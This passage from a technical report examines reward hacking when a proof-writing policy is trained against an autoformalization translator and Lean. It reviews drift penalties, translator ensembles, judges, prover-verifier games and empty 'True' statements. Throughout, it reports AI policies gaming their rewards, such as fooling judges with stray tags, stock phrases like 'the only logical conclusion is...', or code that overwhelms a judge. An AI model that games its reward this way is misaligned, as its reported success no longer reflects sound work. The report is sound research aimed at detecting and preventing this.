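where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further movement brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. The policy can then move about twice as far, but the achievable improvement grows by only about 40%, for 500 times as many labels.

In experiments over that range, the square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, depending on the setup. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so they haven't tested the law by training a policy.

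### Drift penalties and early stopping

The usual way to limit movement is the KL penalty mentioned earlier. In the form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the starting model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

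*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. The paper also notes that some large training runs now succeed without the penalty. But those runs used rule-based rewards, and the penalty matters more when the reward comes from a learned model.

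In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on GSM8K with either a rule-based answer check or a fixed language-model judge that could see the correct answer. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

| Policy and reward | Before training | No penalty | Drift penalty | Gradient penalty |
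|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule-based | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule-based | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge set the reward and there was no drift penalty, the larger policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. With the rule-based reward, the penalty did not help, and it made the smaller policy worse. A translator is more like the judge than the rule-based check, so it would be a mistake to leave out the penalty because others have.

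The last column shows an alternative that doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which is large when a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that many exploits depend on this sensitivity. When they trained their smaller policy without a penalty, it fooled the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as this began. They acknowledge that the method could favor a wrong answer that earns a high reward across many small variations. This may well happen with charitable translation. If a translator corrects a wrong sign however the proof is worded, the reward isn't sensitive to the wording, and the gradient penalty might not discourage the error.

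Sources disagree about whether to keep the reference policy fixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which reward and KL divergence kept rising while a separate test score fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the starting model as the reference and using a stronger penalty or stopping earlier. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset the reference to the current policy at intervals. In a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to a gold-standard reward model. The resets helped only when the policy trained for a long time between them, and one of the four policies didn't improve. For a translator with known charitable errors, the fixed reference seems safer, since each reset lets the policy move further from the texts people audited.

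A trainer who wants to stop early also needs a sign that soundness has peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the grading rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrank as training taught the policy to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside panel's score, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. For proofs, a reference solution could perhaps replace the rubric, but that would need testing.

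### A faithful measure that trained badly

A translator may not be a good training reward, even on texts that it reads correctly. A small exploratory experiment from 2026 illustrates this with a much simpler component, the rule that extracts a final answer from a written solution. It compared three rules on GSM8K. The lenient rule accepted the correct number anywhere in the text, the last-number rule took the last number, and the tag rule took only a number inside answer tags. Each rule was compared on 500 solutions with a language model that identified the intended answer, using an F1 score, which combines missed answers and false matches and is 1 for a perfect rule. The last-number rule agreed best, scoring 0.94, against 0.81 for the lenient rule and 0.47 for the tag rule.

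Each rule then served as the reward for training a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 problems. When the policy always chose the most probable next fragment of text, its accuracy was 46% before training. Accuracy stayed at 46% after training with the lenient rule, rose to 48% with the tag rule, and fell to 32% with the last-number rule, even though that rule was the most faithful measure.

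The drop from 46% to 32% is seven problems out of 50, from one run per rule, so it could be due to chance. When the policy sampled its answers, as it had during training, the last-number reward improved accuracy from 26.5% to 32.5% and came second to the lenient rule. That comparison used the last-number rule for scoring, which should have favored the policy trained on it. The experiment is far too small to justify choosing a less faithful translator, but it is a reason to compare candidate translators in short training runs as well as on fixed texts.

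### Refreshing the translator

A refresh begins with a sample of texts that the current translator accepted. Qualified readers judge each proof and compare it with the Lean code. Where the translator repaired an error, an expert writes a translation that preserves the error or picks one from several of the translator's outputs. The trainer retrains the translator to prefer these versions and tests it on labeled texts held out of training. The sample should also include sound proofs and rejected ones, because a translator retrained only on false acceptances might reject more proofs, whether or not they are sound.

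*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its outputs. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the outputs and led it to approve wrong results. After that run, the researchers added a simple check on output style, and the exploit didn't return in follow-up runs. A translator that corrects ordinary mathematical slips would be harder to fix, because the proofs that exploit it needn't look unusual.

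Labels are probably the main cost of refreshing the translator. If a reader earns $80 an hour and takes half an hour per proof, each label costs $40, and reading 300 accepted proofs costs $12,000. If 30% of those proofs are false acceptances, the trainer gets 90 examples. If only 5% are, finding 90 examples takes 1,800 proofs and $72,000. Each error therefore costs more to find early, when false acceptances are rare. Waiting lowers that cost but gives the policy time to learn to exploit the errors. Computing can cost much less than labeling when the models are small. In *Steering RL Training*, runs that needed an extra processor cost about $60 each.

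Automatic labels would reduce the cost of retraining the translator. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between improving a model that checks written proofs and using it to train the model that writes them. It labels hard-to-check proofs by spending more computation on checking, without human annotation. For translators, *FormaRL* (2025) gives a reward only if Lean accepts the translation's syntax and a language model judges that its meaning matches the original, so it doesn't need translations written by experts. But if the labeling model misses the translator's repairs, retraining will reinforce them.

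Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated refreshing from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

b · d · log k.

Going from one round to two brings the same improvement as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The labeling cost doubles each time, so the first refresh gives the most improvement for the money. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add. It must also fail when the rounds become short enough.

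Acceptance rates from before and after a refresh are not comparable. The trainer can run the old and new translators on the same texts to see how much of a change comes from the translator. A sharp fall may be a good sign, but it can also leave the policy with little to learn from, because GRPO gets no signal from problems where every answer fails. Returning to a version of the policy from before the error became common would avoid this, but would mean repeating some of the training.

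## Several translators and second judges

Retraining a translator removes only the errors that somebody has found and labeled. A trainer can also run several translators on each text, in case they make different mistakes, or add a judge that compares the prose with the Lean code before the policy receives a reward.

### Four ways to combine translators

Suppose three translators each try to turn the same text into Lean code that passes, and each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward could be any of these:

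- the average score;
- 1 if at least two translators succeed;
- 1 only if all three succeed;
- the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalizes disagreement.

Suppose three translators each accept a sound text with probability 0.5 and a flawed one with probability 0.2. If they succeed or fail independently, all three accept a sound text with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and a flawed one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Requiring all three to accept therefore makes a sound text about 16 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, compared with 2.5 times for a single translator.

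But the translators may share a blind spot. Suppose 15% of flawed texts contain only errors that all three always repair. To keep its overall rate at 0.2, each translator then accepts the other flawed texts about 5.9% of the time. All three accept a flawed text with probability

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.150,

which is higher than the 0.125 for sound texts. The table compares the average reward under all four rules, with λ = 0.5.

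| Rule | Sound | Flawed, independent errors | Flawed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Majority | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.158 |
| Average minus disagreement penalty | 0.417 | 0.147 | 0.184 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.150 |

Flawed texts come out ahead only under the strictest rule, because a sound text must then be accepted by all three translators, and a text in the blind spot always is. This result assumes that the translators accept sound texts independently, which is unrealistic because some sound texts, such as short algebraic proofs, are easy for all of them. If all three always accepted the same 1 in 20 sound texts, and each still accepted half of all sound texts, then 15.1% of sound texts would pass, putting them narrowly ahead again.

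The problem is more serious than the averages indicate, because texts in the blind spot earn the full reward under every rule, while sound texts earn at most 0.5 on average. If the policy can learn to write such texts, none of these rules prevents exploitation. Combining translators helps when only one of them repairs an error, because the majority rule requires at least one other translator to accept the text.

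A stricter check also reduces the training signal, because the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which no proof passes. For a group of eight sound proofs, the chance of this is 0.4% with one translator and 34% if all three must accept.

Adding translators helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the scores of any two translators have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n translators is (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of a single one. For flawed texts in the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.71, so three translators reduce the variance only as much as 1.2 independent ones would, and an unlimited number only as much as 1.4.

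*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates reward hacking. The proof relies on the fact that training on a reward close to the true reward also improves the true reward. However, it measures closeness on texts the model produces before training, and averaging cannot cancel an error that all the reward models make.

Correlations between pairs of translators don't determine how often all the translators fail together, a result that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites from related work. For example, suppose each of three translators accepts half of the flawed texts, and each pair jointly accepts a quarter. All three might accept the same quarter, or they might have no accepted text in common. An audit therefore has to count the flawed texts that every translator accepts.

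### Evidence from reward models and judges

Early results with ensembles were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-standard setup of Gao and colleagues but combined the scores of five small reward models. The five shared a base model and data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement.

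When the policy only chose the best of many answers, taking the lowest of the five scores or penalizing disagreement among them eliminated overoptimization, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times larger, which hurt performance.

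Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more as a policy was trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In a summarization task where the reward model picked the best of several outputs, its choice beat the starting model's output 90.0% of the time with an ensemble from different runs, 87.3% with an ensemble from the same run, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

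Even in the more diverse ensembles, all members rewarded some of the same flaws. Policies trained to be helpful put about half of their answers in list form, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can capture uncertainty about borderline cases but underestimate it for texts far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

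A more recent experiment used models from different families. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K without giving the policy or its judge the correct answers. The judge was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

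Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Averaging logarithms is stricter than averaging probabilities because one low value pulls the result down sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. Even under this stricter rule, the policy found wording that most of the judges accepted.

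Translators are likely to share blind spots too, since many have similar base models, training data and prompts. All seven models that Gui and colleagues tested tended to revert edits to proofs. Three copies of one translator trained with different seeds would probably repair many of the same errors.

The errors that make translators reject *sound* texts may be more varied. One translator may invent a lemma name where another uses the right one, and no single prose style suited every model in the tests by Gui and colleagues. Requiring all three translators to succeed works badly when false acceptances are shared and false rejections are independent. Accepting a text if any translator succeeds does better in the blind-spot example. Sound texts would pass 87.5% of the time and flawed ones 29%, a ratio of 3.0 instead of 2.5. But training could still exploit the blind spot, and if the false acceptances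 were independent, the ratio would fall to 1.8. A trainer needs to measure the overlap in both false acceptances and false rejections before choosing a rule.

### Judges that compare statements

Unlike another translator, a second judge looks for mismatches between the prose and the Lean code. In MAGENTA, the judge reads the problem, the proposed answer and the formal statement before any proof search begins. It rejects statements with missing assumptions, changed constants or assumptions that make the problem trivial.

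Leang and colleagues tested the judge by running MAGENTA with and without it on the 30 problems of a 2026 competition. Without the judge, the system returned proofs for 11 problems, five of which certified a wrong answer. With the judge, it returned proofs for 19 problems, all with the right answer. This is a large improvement, but 19 correct cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The test also compared only final answers, so it would miss a translation that changed the problem's statement but kept the right answer.

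MAGENTA keeps requesting new statements until one compiles and the judge approves it. One of its translators needed about 120 attempts to cover all the problems. Even without training, repeated attempts make a wrong approval more likely, because each unfaithful statement is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

Checking that the formal statement is correct also doesn't check the written argument. On problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Leang and colleagues found gaps between the explanations and the verified proofs. They added a final judge that compares the two and sends incomplete explanations back, which led to more complete reasoning in the examples they examined. For a policy that writes proofs, this comparison matters more than checking the statement, because a translator can repair a wrong step without changing the statement.

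Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, developed a theory of what an imperfect judge adds. They consider a loop that revises a translation until it passes a set of checks. Let c be the share of problems for which the loop returns a correct translation, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. A new judge rejects a fraction f of the correct translations and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. If the loop sees the same candidates in the same order, the new share of wrong results, w′, satisfies

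m · w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c · f.

If c is 60%, w is 20%, f is 10% and m is 30%, then w′ lies between 6% and 26%. An extra judge can make the results worse because it may reject a correct translation, and the loop may then continue until a wrong one passes.

The error rates depend heavily on the material. When Xu and colleagues compared their judges with human annotations, the judge that checked individual statements missed 9.8% of the unfaithful ones on miniF2F, but 73.3% on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate theorems. It still agreed with the annotators 90.5% of the time on ProofNet, because most of the statements were faithful. Agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for catching unfaithful statements.

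A second check of a different kind helped little. A judge that looked for missing claims overlooked 92% of the unfaithful translations that the statement judge had missed. Both judges were the same language model with different instructions, so this is another case of shared errors.

How the system combines the judge with Lean also matters. Xu and colleagues' loop kept any revision that improved Lean's verdict, even if a judge flagged a change in meaning. They traced five cases on the Lean problems in which a faithful translation became unfaithful. In three of them, the loop kept the change because Lean's verdict had improved, and in two of those three a judge had objected. A reward that adds points from Lean and the judge has a similar weakness, since a repaired proof still earns Lean's points. Requiring both checks to pass avoids this weakness.

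### Translating the code back

Another test translates the Lean code back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) also translates that English into formal code again and uses an automated solver to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper tests the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law rather than on mathematics.

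The solver's verdict was informative but far from conclusive. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and looked for contradictions or unrelated content. Averaged over all the experiments, it found them in about 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence check and 29% of those that failed. These figures are rough because the model is unreliable on legal text.

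The equivalence check can miss charitable translation. In the cubic example, the first translation corrects the wrong factorization to (x − 1)²(x + 1). The back-translation describes this corrected version, and the second translation reproduces it. The two Lean versions agree, but neither matches the policy's text. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect errors that affect both translations in the same way. Comparing the policy's prose with the back-translated prose would show that the square had moved, but that comparison again needs a person or a learned judge.

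Such judges can be sensitive to their instructions. When the two formal versions disagreed, Amrollahi and colleagues asked a language model which of the three translation steps had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 attributed 84% of the failed traffic rules to the first step. When the researchers removed the instruction to examine the steps in order, that figure fell to 9%.

### Proving that two statements agree

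If someone has already written a trusted formal statement, a program can try to prove that the translator's version is equivalent to it. But plain logical equivalence is too weak a test. Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, so each statement implies the other, and a prover can establish the equivalence by proving them separately. A stronger prover can prove more unrelated true statements equivalent in this way.

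Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, therefore restrict how one statement may be turned into the other. They allow four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as changing the order of two conditions;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- changing variables, for example by substituting a specific value for a general one;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of several conclusions.

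Two statements count as equivalent only if such steps lead from each to the other. A weakened statement therefore doesn't count as equivalent to the original, because no such steps lead from the weaker statement to the stronger one.

A search program based on this idea accepted none of 832 pairs that human labels marked as different, while an earlier method accepted eight. After Li and colleagues corrected some of the labels, their program recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol write equivalence proofs and used a second program to audit them. With some prompts, the model proved both directions for about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the audit rejected all of them. The rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, since the researchers had picked most of those pairs for relabeling partly because the audit hadn't accepted them in both directions.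 But the audit also raised the share of equivalent pairs recognized, from 65.4% with the search program to 81.1% on a slightly larger set.

The method offers less protection in a training loop than one would expect from these numbers. If a trusted statement of the theorem exists, the trainer can give it to the prover instead of translating the policy's statement. A match also shows only that the Lean statement is the intended one, so a policy can make a wrong claim and still pass if the translator restores the correct theorem. A mistake in the reference also passes if the translator copies it.

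Equivalence proofs are better suited to auditing a translator. A tester can make the same change to a problem's prose and its formal version, give the translator the changed prose, and check whether its output is provably equivalent to the changed formal version. A translator that restores the original problem would fail, and no language model would have to judge the result. This works for statements, but auditing written arguments the same way would require a trusted formal version of every step.

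### When the policy trains against the judge

In the earlier example with a judge, 25% of sound texts and 40% of flawed ones passed Lean, and the judge approved 90% of the sound texts and 50% of the flawed ones. Sound texts are rewarded more often only while the judge approves less than about 56% of flawed ones. If training raises the approval rate for flawed texts from 50% to 60%, they are rewarded more often than sound texts, even though the judge still approves sound texts at a higher rate.

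The error rates that Xu and colleagues measured show how much the statement judge's reliability can vary before training starts. With its error rates on miniF2F, about 24% of sound texts and 4% of flawed ones in this example would pass both checks. With its error rates on ProofNet, 25% of sound texts and 29% of flawed ones would pass, so the judge would fail before the policy had adapted to it. Those rates come from statements rather than proofs, and the bounds on w′ don't cover training, because a changing policy produces different candidates. Xu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

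A few trustworthy checks can help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The logarithm in their reward may also explain why so few were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the judge can't see the answer, a gain of about 0.1 in the reward. If the judge sees that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the loss is about 9. One such loss in 100 problems roughly cancels the gains on the other 99. A reward of 0 or 1 from Lean has no such penalty. Standard GRPO would also remove most of the penalty's effect, because it divides by each group's standard deviation, a step Rentschler and Roberts chose to leave out. Checking 1% of proofs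 might therefore achieve much less in a loop with a translator. In a run with 100,000 groups of eight proofs, checking every proof in 1% of the groups would also mean reading 8,000 proofs, which would cost $320,000 at $40 each.

A trainer should also keep at least one judge out of the reward and use it only for measurement, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their reference panel. That judge should share as little as possible with the judges used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, and with a general language model not trained on those preferences. They found more reward hacking when they used the language model as the evaluator.

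## Training the translator against the policy

A trainer can try to train the translator on flawed proofs until it copies their errors into Lean instead of repairing them. Unlike adding translators or judges, this aims to change how an individual translator handles a flawed proof. Further training of the policy then moves it toward errors that the new translator still repairs, and the trainer uses those errors in the next round of translator training.

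### One round of training

Unlike an ordinary refresh, this procedure includes texts that the trainer has deliberately made wrong. A round has five steps:

1. Freeze the translator and train the policy against it.
2. Collect texts that earned a reward, together with their Lean code.
3. Assemble flawed texts, either by finding real errors among the accepted texts or by planting errors in sound ones.
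4. Train the translator to keep these errors visible in its code while still turning sound texts into code that passes.
5. Freeze the new translator, resume training the policy, and repeat.

Finding real errors in proofs requires expert readers, but a script can plant errors and record where they are. In the earlier proof that x = 7 if 2x + 3 = 17, for example, a script can change 14 to 16 in both the prose and a faithful Lean translation. The altered code is then the right translation of the altered prose, and Lean rejects the changed line. The edits that Gui and colleagues used to test translators could supply training examples in the same way.

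If the translator earns a reward whenever Lean rejects its translation of an altered text, it can learn to write broken code for any text that looks odd. A stricter test would reverse the edit in the translator's output and run Lean on both versions. The code should fail with the edit and pass without it. A translator that repairs the error fails this test because its code already passes, and one that writes broken code fails because reversing the edit doesn't fix the code. Deleted justifications are harder to test because there is nothing in the code to reverse. The trainer has to determine whether the code supplies an argument that the prose lacks.

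The original texts also have to be sound. An accepted text may already contain an error that the translator repaired. If the script plants a second error and copies the existing Lean code, the example teaches the translator to preserve the planted error and repair the original one. Human-written proofs with carefully checked translations avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the policy's prose.

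### Errors that no script would plant

A planted error usually clashes with the text around it. For example, after the script changes 14 to 16, the proof still concludes that x = 7. A policy that makes a mistake is more likely to build on it, as in the wrong proof about the cubic, where the claim about signs refers to the wrong factors. A translator trained only on planted errors might learn to preserve numbers that look out of place but still repair a mistake that the rest of the argument relies on. The source of an error also mattered in *FaithformBench*, where Goedel repaired more errors made by simple rules than errors written by a language model.

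Training the translator also changes which errors the policy can still exploit. Once proofs with wrong signs and numbers no longer pass, any remaining false acceptances come from other flaws, such as a vague step or a missing idea. A script can delete a sentence from a proof, but it can't easily identify the sentence that contains the main idea.

A trainer could instead train a second policy to write flawed texts that pass. This requires an automatic way to tell that the texts are flawed. For problems with a known answer, a wrong final answer shows this. For proofs, the trainer could supply a statement already disproved in Lean. Any text that claims to prove it must be wrong, so if the translation passes, the translator has changed the statement. But this method provides no labels for bad arguments for *true* theorems, which are the main concern when the theorem is chosen in advance.

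### Prover-verifier games

Researchers have studied this kind of contest with verifiers that judge an answer instead of translating it. In the version introduced by Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, two networks work on a yes-or-no question x. The prover sends a message z, and the verifier uses it to predict the correct answer y. Their losses are

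- verifier: −log p(y | x, z)
- prover: −log p(yes | x, z)

The verifier scores well when it judges a claim correctly, while the prover scores well whenever the verifier accepts the claim, even if it is false. The aim is to train a verifier that accepts true claims when given a good message and rejects false claims whatever the message.

The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer, because the verifier would use that information against it. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits before it sees the question and the prover then responds, the game's equilibria are exactly the reliable arrangements. If both choose at once, there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. A translator that proves every theorem without using the written argument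 would resemble that verifier.

In one experiment, each image contained a plus sign in one of two colors, and the verifier could examine only part of the image. The prover sent it coordinates of where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and continued to optimize the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When the researchers optimized the messages directly, it rejected 99% of them. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer, rejected none. Both verifiers accepted every true claim. These figures fit the term in the paper's captions, specificity (the share of false claims rejected), better than the "precision" label in its tables, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

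*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to written solutions of grade-school math problems. One OpenAI model played two roles. In the *helpful* role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect solutions that did so. The verifier, typically a much smaller language model, scored each solution. A program determined whether a solution was correct by comparing its answer with the known one.

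In each round, a fresh copy of the verifier first trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then trained against it. Keeping the older solutions matters because a verifier trained only on the latest prover's misleading solutions might accept those of earlier provers.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also trained separate attackers with different rewards. After the first round, none of these attackers could fool verifiers pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Verifiers pretrained with a thousandth could be fooled until round 4. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became faster and more accurate with the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were about as easy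 to check as the starting model's and more often correct.

In the variant closest to training a policy against a translator, the prover had no assigned role and maximized the verifier's score until its own accuracy fell below 20%. Its correct and incorrect solutions then became training data for the next verifier. This retraining helped, since the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. But in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as possibly flawed, people became no better at judging the solutions.

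### Separating the solution from its explanation

The gain in readability came with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at 60%, against 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee suggest training a solver for accuracy first and then a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The second model writes prose rather than Lean, but its training can similarly reward it for improving on the solutions it receives.

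| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver plus rewriting model | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The rewriting model kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game may have done poorly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

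The paper's definition of faithfulness is much too weak for checking proofs. A rewritten solution counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the rest of the argument is new. One part of the reward is useful, though. When the solver's answer is wrong, the reward penalizes a rewritten version that the verifier rates as especially convincing. A translator into Lean needs a similar incentive so that wrong arguments still look wrong after translation.

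*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) offers another format for such games. A language model divides a proof into small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It can compare the modules with the original proof and correct discrepancies before it checks each one separately. In a test on 16 research-level proofs, one run found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% when the model checked the whole proof at once. Precision was nearly the same. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in this format directly, but they haven't done so. The checker is still a language model that a policy could learn to fool.

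### What changes when the verifier writes code

Labels of "correct" and "incorrect" are enough to train a verifier that outputs a score, but not a translator, because a bad translation can still lead to a correct verdict. Suppose a translator turns a flawed proof into unreadable code. Lean rejects the code and the policy correctly gets no reward, but Lean would also reject this translator's version of a sound proof. The trainer therefore has to compare the code's content with the original proof. When the translation is faithful, the line that fails in Lean shows where the error is, whereas a low score doesn't show which step is wrong.

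A translator may also be able to solve the problem by itself, and one that contains a strong theorem prover may not need the written proof. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately used verifiers too weak to solve the problems themselves. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. Very small verifiers also failed, perhaps because they couldn't judge the solutions at all.

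A trainer could reduce the translator's ability to fill gaps in a proof without weakening the translation. The trainer would turn each step into a separate Lean claim, as ProofFlow does, and allow only simple tactics to prove the claims. A proof with a missing idea would then be more likely to fail. Some sound proofs that skip routine work would fail too, so the trainer would have to choose the allowed tactics based on what the intended reader can fill in.

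### Rewards that make the translator worse

Researchers already train translators with reinforcement learning, mostly to translate theorem statements. The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the statement's syntax and types. According to *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, a 2025 workshop paper, this reward leads to statements that are valid but empty. An extreme example is

```
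theorem t (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 = 17) : True := by sorry
```

The statement `True` compiles whatever the original problem was. In a training loop, a prover could prove it immediately, so every text translated into it would pass.

To discourage empty statements, the paper adds a measure of meaning to the reward. If a reference translation exists, the reward can use BEq+, an automated comparison with that reference. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues found in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* that BEq+ correlates strongly with human judgment. Otherwise, the reward uses the similarity of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With the best model, the share of single attempts that compiled rose from 17.3% to 26.0%, but the gains on BEq+ were modest, so compilation improved more than meaning even with the combined reward.

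#### A judge and a compiler

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two checks as *FormaRL*: Lean's syntax check and a language model's judgment of the meaning. *FormaRL* requires a statement to pass both, and counts an answer from the judge that the software can't interpret as a failure. *Mathesis* adds the two results, so a statement that passes only one check earns half the maximum reward.

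The difference matters under GRPO. Suppose a group of eight translations contains one faithful statement that compiles, three empty ones that compile, and four that fail both checks. If the judge rejects the empty statements, *Mathesis* still gives each a reward of 1 out of 2, which is above the group's average of 0.625. Their advantage is about +0.5, so training makes them more probable. Under *FormaRL*'s rule, they get a reward of 0 and an advantage of about −0.4. The added points do provide a signal when no translation in the group passes both checks.

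Both rules depend on the judge. In a test by Yu and colleagues on a set of exam problems, an ordinary language-model judge approved every faithful statement, but 27% of the statements it approved were unfaithful. Their own method, which grades each condition and conclusion separately, reduced that share to 6% and recognized 89% of the faithful statements. It still sometimes approved statements that ended in `True`, because all the right conditions appeared somewhere in the code. Human judgments are also imperfect. Tan notes that work on ReForm, a translator trained against a consistency check, found substantial error rates even among experts.

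#### Success at proving

Yu and colleagues then trained the translator again, this time based on proof success. They sampled several formal statements of each problem, discarded those that failed the syntax or meaning check, and sent the rest to a prover. They then used DPO to train the translator to prefer statements that the prover could prove. The table shows the share of Gaokao-Formal, a set of 488 Chinese college entrance exam problems, that four provers solved from different formal statements.

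| Prover | Human-verified statements | Mathesis before proof-success training | Mathesis after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT-7B | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 12.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 15.2% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Mathesis-Prover-7B | 13.7% | 15.6% | 18.0% |

All four provers solved more of the machine-written statements than of the human-verified ones. Yu and colleagues give two explanations. The human-verified versions spell out details, such as the domain of every function, that may be unfamiliar to provers trained on machine-written statements, and the meaning check lets some unfaithful statements through. Training the translator on proof success would favor both statements that leave out such details and unfaithful ones.

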